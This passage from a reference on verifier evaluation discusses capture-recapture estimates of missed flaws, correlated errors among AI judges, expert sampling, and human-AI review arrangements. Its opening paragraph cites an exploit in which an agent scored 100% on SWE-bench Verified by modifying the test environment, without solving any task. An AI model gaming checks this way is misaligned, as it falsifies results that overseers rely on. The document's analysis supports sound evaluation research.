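A verifier can pass this kind of audit and still be easy to exploit. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the official tests correctly classified every attempt the researchers built for 138 of 140 tasks. Yet Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on that benchmark without solving any tasks. The tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify, and the verifier relied on their output. The near-misses imitated honest mistakes, so they did not test for this weakness.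 The researchers therefore call their checks necessary but not sufficient, and note that real attempts may be harder to judge than the ones they built.

The method also needs tasks with a known right answer. A trained discriminator has no written rules for an auditor to read, so the auditor has to rely more on trial and error to find counterexamples.

### Estimating misses from two verifiers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch have tags. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws two verifiers both missed.

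Suppose verifier A flags 80 flawed items, verifier B flags 70, and 60 of these are the same items. (Someone has already removed the false alarms.) The verifiers have found 80 + 70 − 60 = 90 different flaws. B caught 60 of the 80 flaws that A caught, or 75%. If B is equally good at catching flaws that A missed, then its 70 catches are 75% of all the flaws, and the total is

80 × 70 / 60 ≈ 93.

We estimate that about three flaws have escaped both verifiers. The method is appealing here because we can use it to count flaws that nobody has seen.

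But suppose there are really 120 flaws, 30 of which neither verifier caught. B caught 75% of the flaws that A caught, but only 25% (10 of 40) of those that A missed. The flaws that A missed were also harder for B to catch. If the verifiers had been independent, they would have had about 47 catches in common instead of 60. The counts of 80, 70 and 60 are the same whether the total is 93 or 120, so we can't use them to tell which total is right.

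The web study shows how misleading a check on sound items can be. Its two detectors, the open version of Pangram and Binoculars, work in different ways. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, they flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent.

The two detectors' misses were not independent. On two collections of text that models had written or helped to write, the correlation between their misses was 0.27 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they missed exactly the same texts. Each detector caught about 72% of the machine-written texts in the first collection. With a correlation of 0.27, both would miss about 130 of every 1,000 such texts, but capture-recapture would estimate only about 37.

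Capture-recapture therefore works best for estimating the minimum number of flaws the verifiers missed. If the estimate is high, the true number is probably at least that high. A low estimate is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the verifiers miss different flaws.

### Whether different verifiers share errors

Using models from different companies makes their errors more independent, but less so than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine language models from seven families could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

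A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct label was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the number of effective votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

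Newer and more accurate models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between two answers to each question. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 8% of the time overall. In a wider comparison, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's models (0.40).

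Mixing models of different strength helped more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But on that test, the mixed group's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models were wrong much more often. Independence is still useful for estimating how much the verifiers miss, even when it doesn't make their verdict more accurate.

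These models were classifying sentences or choosing answers, not looking for flaws, so the exact correlations may not apply to critics. The text detectors are a closer comparison, and for them a shared developer did matter. On one collection, the open Pangram detector's misses had a correlation of 0.43 with those of the commercial Pangram, but only 0.27 with those of Binoculars.

A second model can still help when the two models share some errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how low a probability one model assigned to another's answer. On a broad test of knowledge, this measure identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be stronger, since the gap in ability had little relationship with the result. However, the models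 were small and fairly old, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that current leading models would disagree less often when one of them is wrong.

Pairing a language model with a verifier that uses a different kind of evidence may work better than adding another language model, as it did with the rule-based checker in the network test. An average correlation can hide this benefit. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such a check may matter mainly on a small set of close votes, and mentions a system that calls a logic solver whenever five models split three to two. But separately designed verifiers can still make the same mistake, as when nanoda and Lean's official kernel accepted the same false proof.

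### Sampling the items that passed

The most direct approach is to have experts closely examine a random sample of the items that the verifier passed. This doesn't depend on two verifiers being independent or on planted defects being realistic. Its main problem is that missed flaws may be very rare.

In the example near the start of this reference, a verifier caught 95 of 100 flaws among 10,000 items. It passed 9,410 items, of which five were flawed. A random sample of 100 passed items would contain no flaws about 95% of the time. But a clean sample of 100 only makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of the passed items are flawed. Since 3% of 9,410 is about 280, experts reviewing the sample could not rule out that the verifier had caught only a quarter of the flaws. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n items puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the flaw rate, so lowering the limit to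 0.1% takes about 3,000 expert reviews.

Experts can use their time better by sampling more heavily where flaws are likely. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a verifier that compares each claim in an AI-written answer with medical guidelines. A stronger model rechecked 300 claims that the verifier had passed and disagreed with it on 11. A practising physician then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

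Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. Simply counting five errors in 100 would exaggerate the problem, because the sample contained far more disputed claims than the verifier normally passes. The researchers therefore weighted each group by its true share:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%.

The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among passed claims is 0.7% to 6.7%. The estimate for all 14,274 passed claims is about 452 errors, with a range of 95 to 963.

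Masimov and colleagues also checked all 606 claims that the verifier had flagged, and 284 were real errors. If another 452 errors got through, the verifier caught only about 39% of the total and missed about 61%, which is a different measure from the 3.2% error rate. The range for the catch rate is roughly 23% to 75%, so it is still very uncertain even with this careful sample.

Checking the flags was also worthwhile because the system automatically rewrote any claim that the verifier flagged, including many that were correct. The rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers.

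The verifier also missed many errors in one run that it caught in another. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the physician confirmed, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. The verifier had flagged all 59 at least once during the experiment, so this comparison leaves out any error it missed every time.

A more basic limit of sampling is that experts can count only the flaws they notice. *One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, cites a software vendor's paper in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in the result, and some of the extra findings may be false alarms. But even if half the notes the reviewer flagged were fine, the clinicians would have missed about half of the flawed ones.

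Showing experts a verifier's reasoning after they have given their own verdict can reveal what they overlooked. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues did this in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), with a verifier for AI agents that operate web browsers. The verifier examines an agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent completed its task.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The verifier's kappa with human labels was 0.64 on 140 runs labelled in-house and 0.58 on 106 labelled by outside annotators. The outside annotators' kappa with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57. The set of 106 is the fairer test because the researchers had used the set of 140 to develop the verifier.

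If a failed run counts as a flaw, the verifier missed 1% of failures on the first set and 8% on the second. Its false alarm rate was much higher, at 32% and 31%. These rates are hard to interpret because the annotators disagreed with one another so often that some of the verifier's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. A verifier that was better than the annotators could have the same kappa as one that was slightly worse than they were.

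After the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. If they were right to change their minds, researchers relying only on unaided annotators would have counted those failures as successes. But some annotators may have deferred to the verifier because its explanation sounded confident. Other people could test this by examining the relevant screenshots without knowing the verifier's verdict.

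## Dividing the work between people and verifiers

When a person and a verifier disagree, most experiments let the person make the final decision after seeing the verifier's verdict. People are usually more accurate with the verdict than without it, but often less accurate than the verifier alone.

### Viewers who saw a detector's prediction

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that used the winning detector from a large contest for identifying fake videos. In one, 5,524 people compared pairs of videos without help. In the other, 9,492 people judged one video at a time, then saw the detector's estimate of how likely it was to be fake and could change their answer.

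The researchers had recruited 304 of these 9,492 people, and the rest found the website themselves. The recruited participants classified 66% of the videos correctly at first and 73% after seeing the detector's estimate. The detector classified 80% of the same videos correctly, so the average participant would have done better by copying it. Groh and colleagues report that people and the detector together were more accurate than either alone, but this is true only when the answers of many participants are averaged.

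On the 40 videos that the detector classified correctly, its estimate raised participants' accuracy scores by an average of 10.4%. On the ten where it was wrong or undecided, their scores fell by 2.7%. The harm was much greater on two extra videos, fakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the detector rated as only 2% and 8% likely to be fake. The share of participants who recognised the fake fell from 56% to 34% for the Kim video and from 70% to 55% for the Putin video.

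People had good reason to trust their own judgment of these two videos, because they could consider whether either leader would speak English or say such things, while the detector only analysed faces. But participants spent a median of three seconds reconsidering their answers, compared with 22 seconds on their first judgment.

The detector is old, and whether people or software is more accurate also depends on the material. In *Is this real?*, software beat people at identifying fake images of faces, but people beat a different program at identifying fake videos.

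### When people with AI beat both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

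The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments they cite shows both patterns, using the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
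| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, giving people the final say works worst when they cannot see the flaws.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was the same: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better when people and the AI did different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference.

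There are exceptions to the average. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people check legal requirements. The AI alone did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, but assisted reviewers outperformed the AI on most of them. They caught most of the AI's incorrect recommendations but followed some.

### How selective people need to be

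People can have some ability to recognise bad advice and still make decisions less accurate by overriding it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 39% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones. But right answers were three times as common, so in every 100 decisions the overrides fixed about 10 errors and introduced about 21, which left accuracy at about 64%. Richer displays made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

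To break even, these participants would have had to override wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones. With a verifier that is right 95% of the time, they would have needed to override wrong answers at 19 times the rate. It is therefore harder for people to improve on a better verifier by intuition.

People could in principle learn from experience how far to trust a verifier, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People reviewing flaws they cannot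 see usually don't get that feedback either.

### What checkable evidence changes

When a verifier reports a flaw with a crashing input or a short counterexample, a person can confirm the flaw even if they could never have found it, so there is no need to choose between the verifier's verdict and the person's unaided judgment. When a verifier passes an item, there is usually nothing similar to check unless the item is a formal proof.

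A quoted passage is weaker evidence, because a reader can confirm that it is real but still has to judge whether it is relevant and its source reliable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested how much such evidence helps people check sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work, and the main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

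Raters' overall accuracy clearly improved only when they were shown just search results and quotations. These raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had also found that people rely too much on AI explanations when they check facts.

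Once the raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. The best form of help therefore depends on the judges' skill, and an organisation would need to keep testing which form works best.

When a verifier gives only a score, the person has no reasoning to check and has to decide based on the verifier's measured error rates on similar material and how common flaws are. It makes sense to overrule the score when the person has evidence the verifier lacked, such as knowing that Kim does not give speeches in English. A feeling that the clip sounds real is a much weaker reason, especially if the verifier was built to detect things people don't notice.

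### Asking people only when the verifier is unsure

Another option is to accept the verifier's confident verdicts and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues found that this made fact-checking more accurate. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When people decided the 280 uncertain ones by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they could see the search results and quotations. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

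*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) later tried the method on a wider range of tasks, including detecting deception, and the gain almost disappeared. The AI was 68.9% accurate alone and 69.3% accurate with people's help, a difference that could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so sending exactly those items to people could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were, and on the deception tasks it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than guessing.

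The study used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and people without special expertise, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models or judges. But whichever verifier is used, this method will never send a person the items on which the verifier is confidently wrong.

### Three arrangements compared

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are flawed. A verifier catches 80% of the flaws and a person catches 70%. Each wrongly flags 10% of the sound items, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results of dividing the work between them in different ways. In the last row, an expert who is right 95% of the time settles their disagreements.

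| Arrangement | Flaws missed (of 100) | Sound items rejected (of 900) | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Verifier rejects what it flags, person reviews the rest | 6 | 171 | 830 |
| Person reviews only what the verifier flags | 44 | 9 | 170 |
| Both judge every item, expert settles disagreements | 8 | 17 | 1,000, plus 200 by the expert |

**Reviewing what passes.** When a person reviews only the items the verifier passes, a flaw has to get past both, so few flaws survive. But either can reject a sound item, so false alarms add up. This arrangement suits cases where flawed items are plentiful and losing some sound ones is acceptable, such as sorting AI-written proofs, where a filter can greatly reduce the number of expert reviews needed to find each valid proof. Someone should still sample the rejected items, because otherwise nobody will notice the 90 sound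 ones among them.

**Reviewing only the flags.** This arrangement misses more flaws, because an item is rejected only if the verifier and the person both judge it flawed. The verifier fails to flag 20 flaws, and the person then wrongly dismisses 24 of the 80 it did flag. Checkable evidence can prevent those wrong dismissals. If every real flaw the verifier flagged came with an input that crashes the program, the person could confirm all 80, which would leave 20 misses and no false alarms. Without such evidence, people may still help by removing false alarms, as the contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews did. The arrangement suits large volumes of material with few flaws, or cases in which a wrong rejection does serious harm.

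**Judging separately** keeps both kinds of error low, but it takes the most work, and flaws that both the person and the verifier overlook never reach the expert. It is worthwhile when misses and false alarms both do serious harm and people and verifiers tend to make different mistakes. In Warren and colleagues' listening experiment, people and detectors were both wrong on only about 6% of the clips from ASVspoof, so a perfect expert could have brought accuracy to about 94%.

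But this works only if the expert can judge the disputed items. If the expert in the example could only guess, the arrangement would miss 25 flaws and reject 90 sound items, which is slightly worse than the verifier alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used judgments from ten existing datasets, including Groh and colleagues' videos, to simulate a version of this arrangement in which an ordinary second person breaks ties. On average, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. People who saw the advice tended to keep their first answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A tie-breaker who had not seen the advice sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

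However, tie-breakers were worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tie-breakers sided with that person only 47% of the time, while people who had seen the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. The arrangement still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance, it did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. A second untrained judge is therefore little help with flaws that people cannot see.

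### Accusations based on a score

If a program is wrongly reported to crash on a certain input, the developer loses some time but can run the program on that input and show that it doesn't crash. A student whose essay wrongly gets a high score from a detector may be accused of cheating and has no specific claim to disprove, because the score doesn't identify anything the student did.

A low error rate can also mislead when the same person is checked many times. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and an honest student submits 40 essays over a degree. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 33%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. If the errors instead depend on a student's style, fewer honest students will be flagged, but the same ones will be flagged repeatedly, and each new flag will seem to confirm the earlier ones.

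A score can be a reason to look for other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay. Any penalty should rest on that evidence, and the student should be able to see it and respond. Keeping false alarms rare is also worth some extra misses here, although a low score is then weak evidence that a student wrote the essay.

Banning detectors would not remove the problem, because people also act on their own suspicions. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied prohibited AI-written essays, but it did not screen for them or have a process for deciding whether an applicant had broken the rule. In the experiment, admissions officers still gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and GPTZero's classification. Something else the officers disliked about those essays could have caused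 both the suspicion and the low marks. But GPTZero did not classify about a third of the suspected essays as AI-written, so some applicants may lose marks for essays they wrote themselves, without learning that anyone suspected them.
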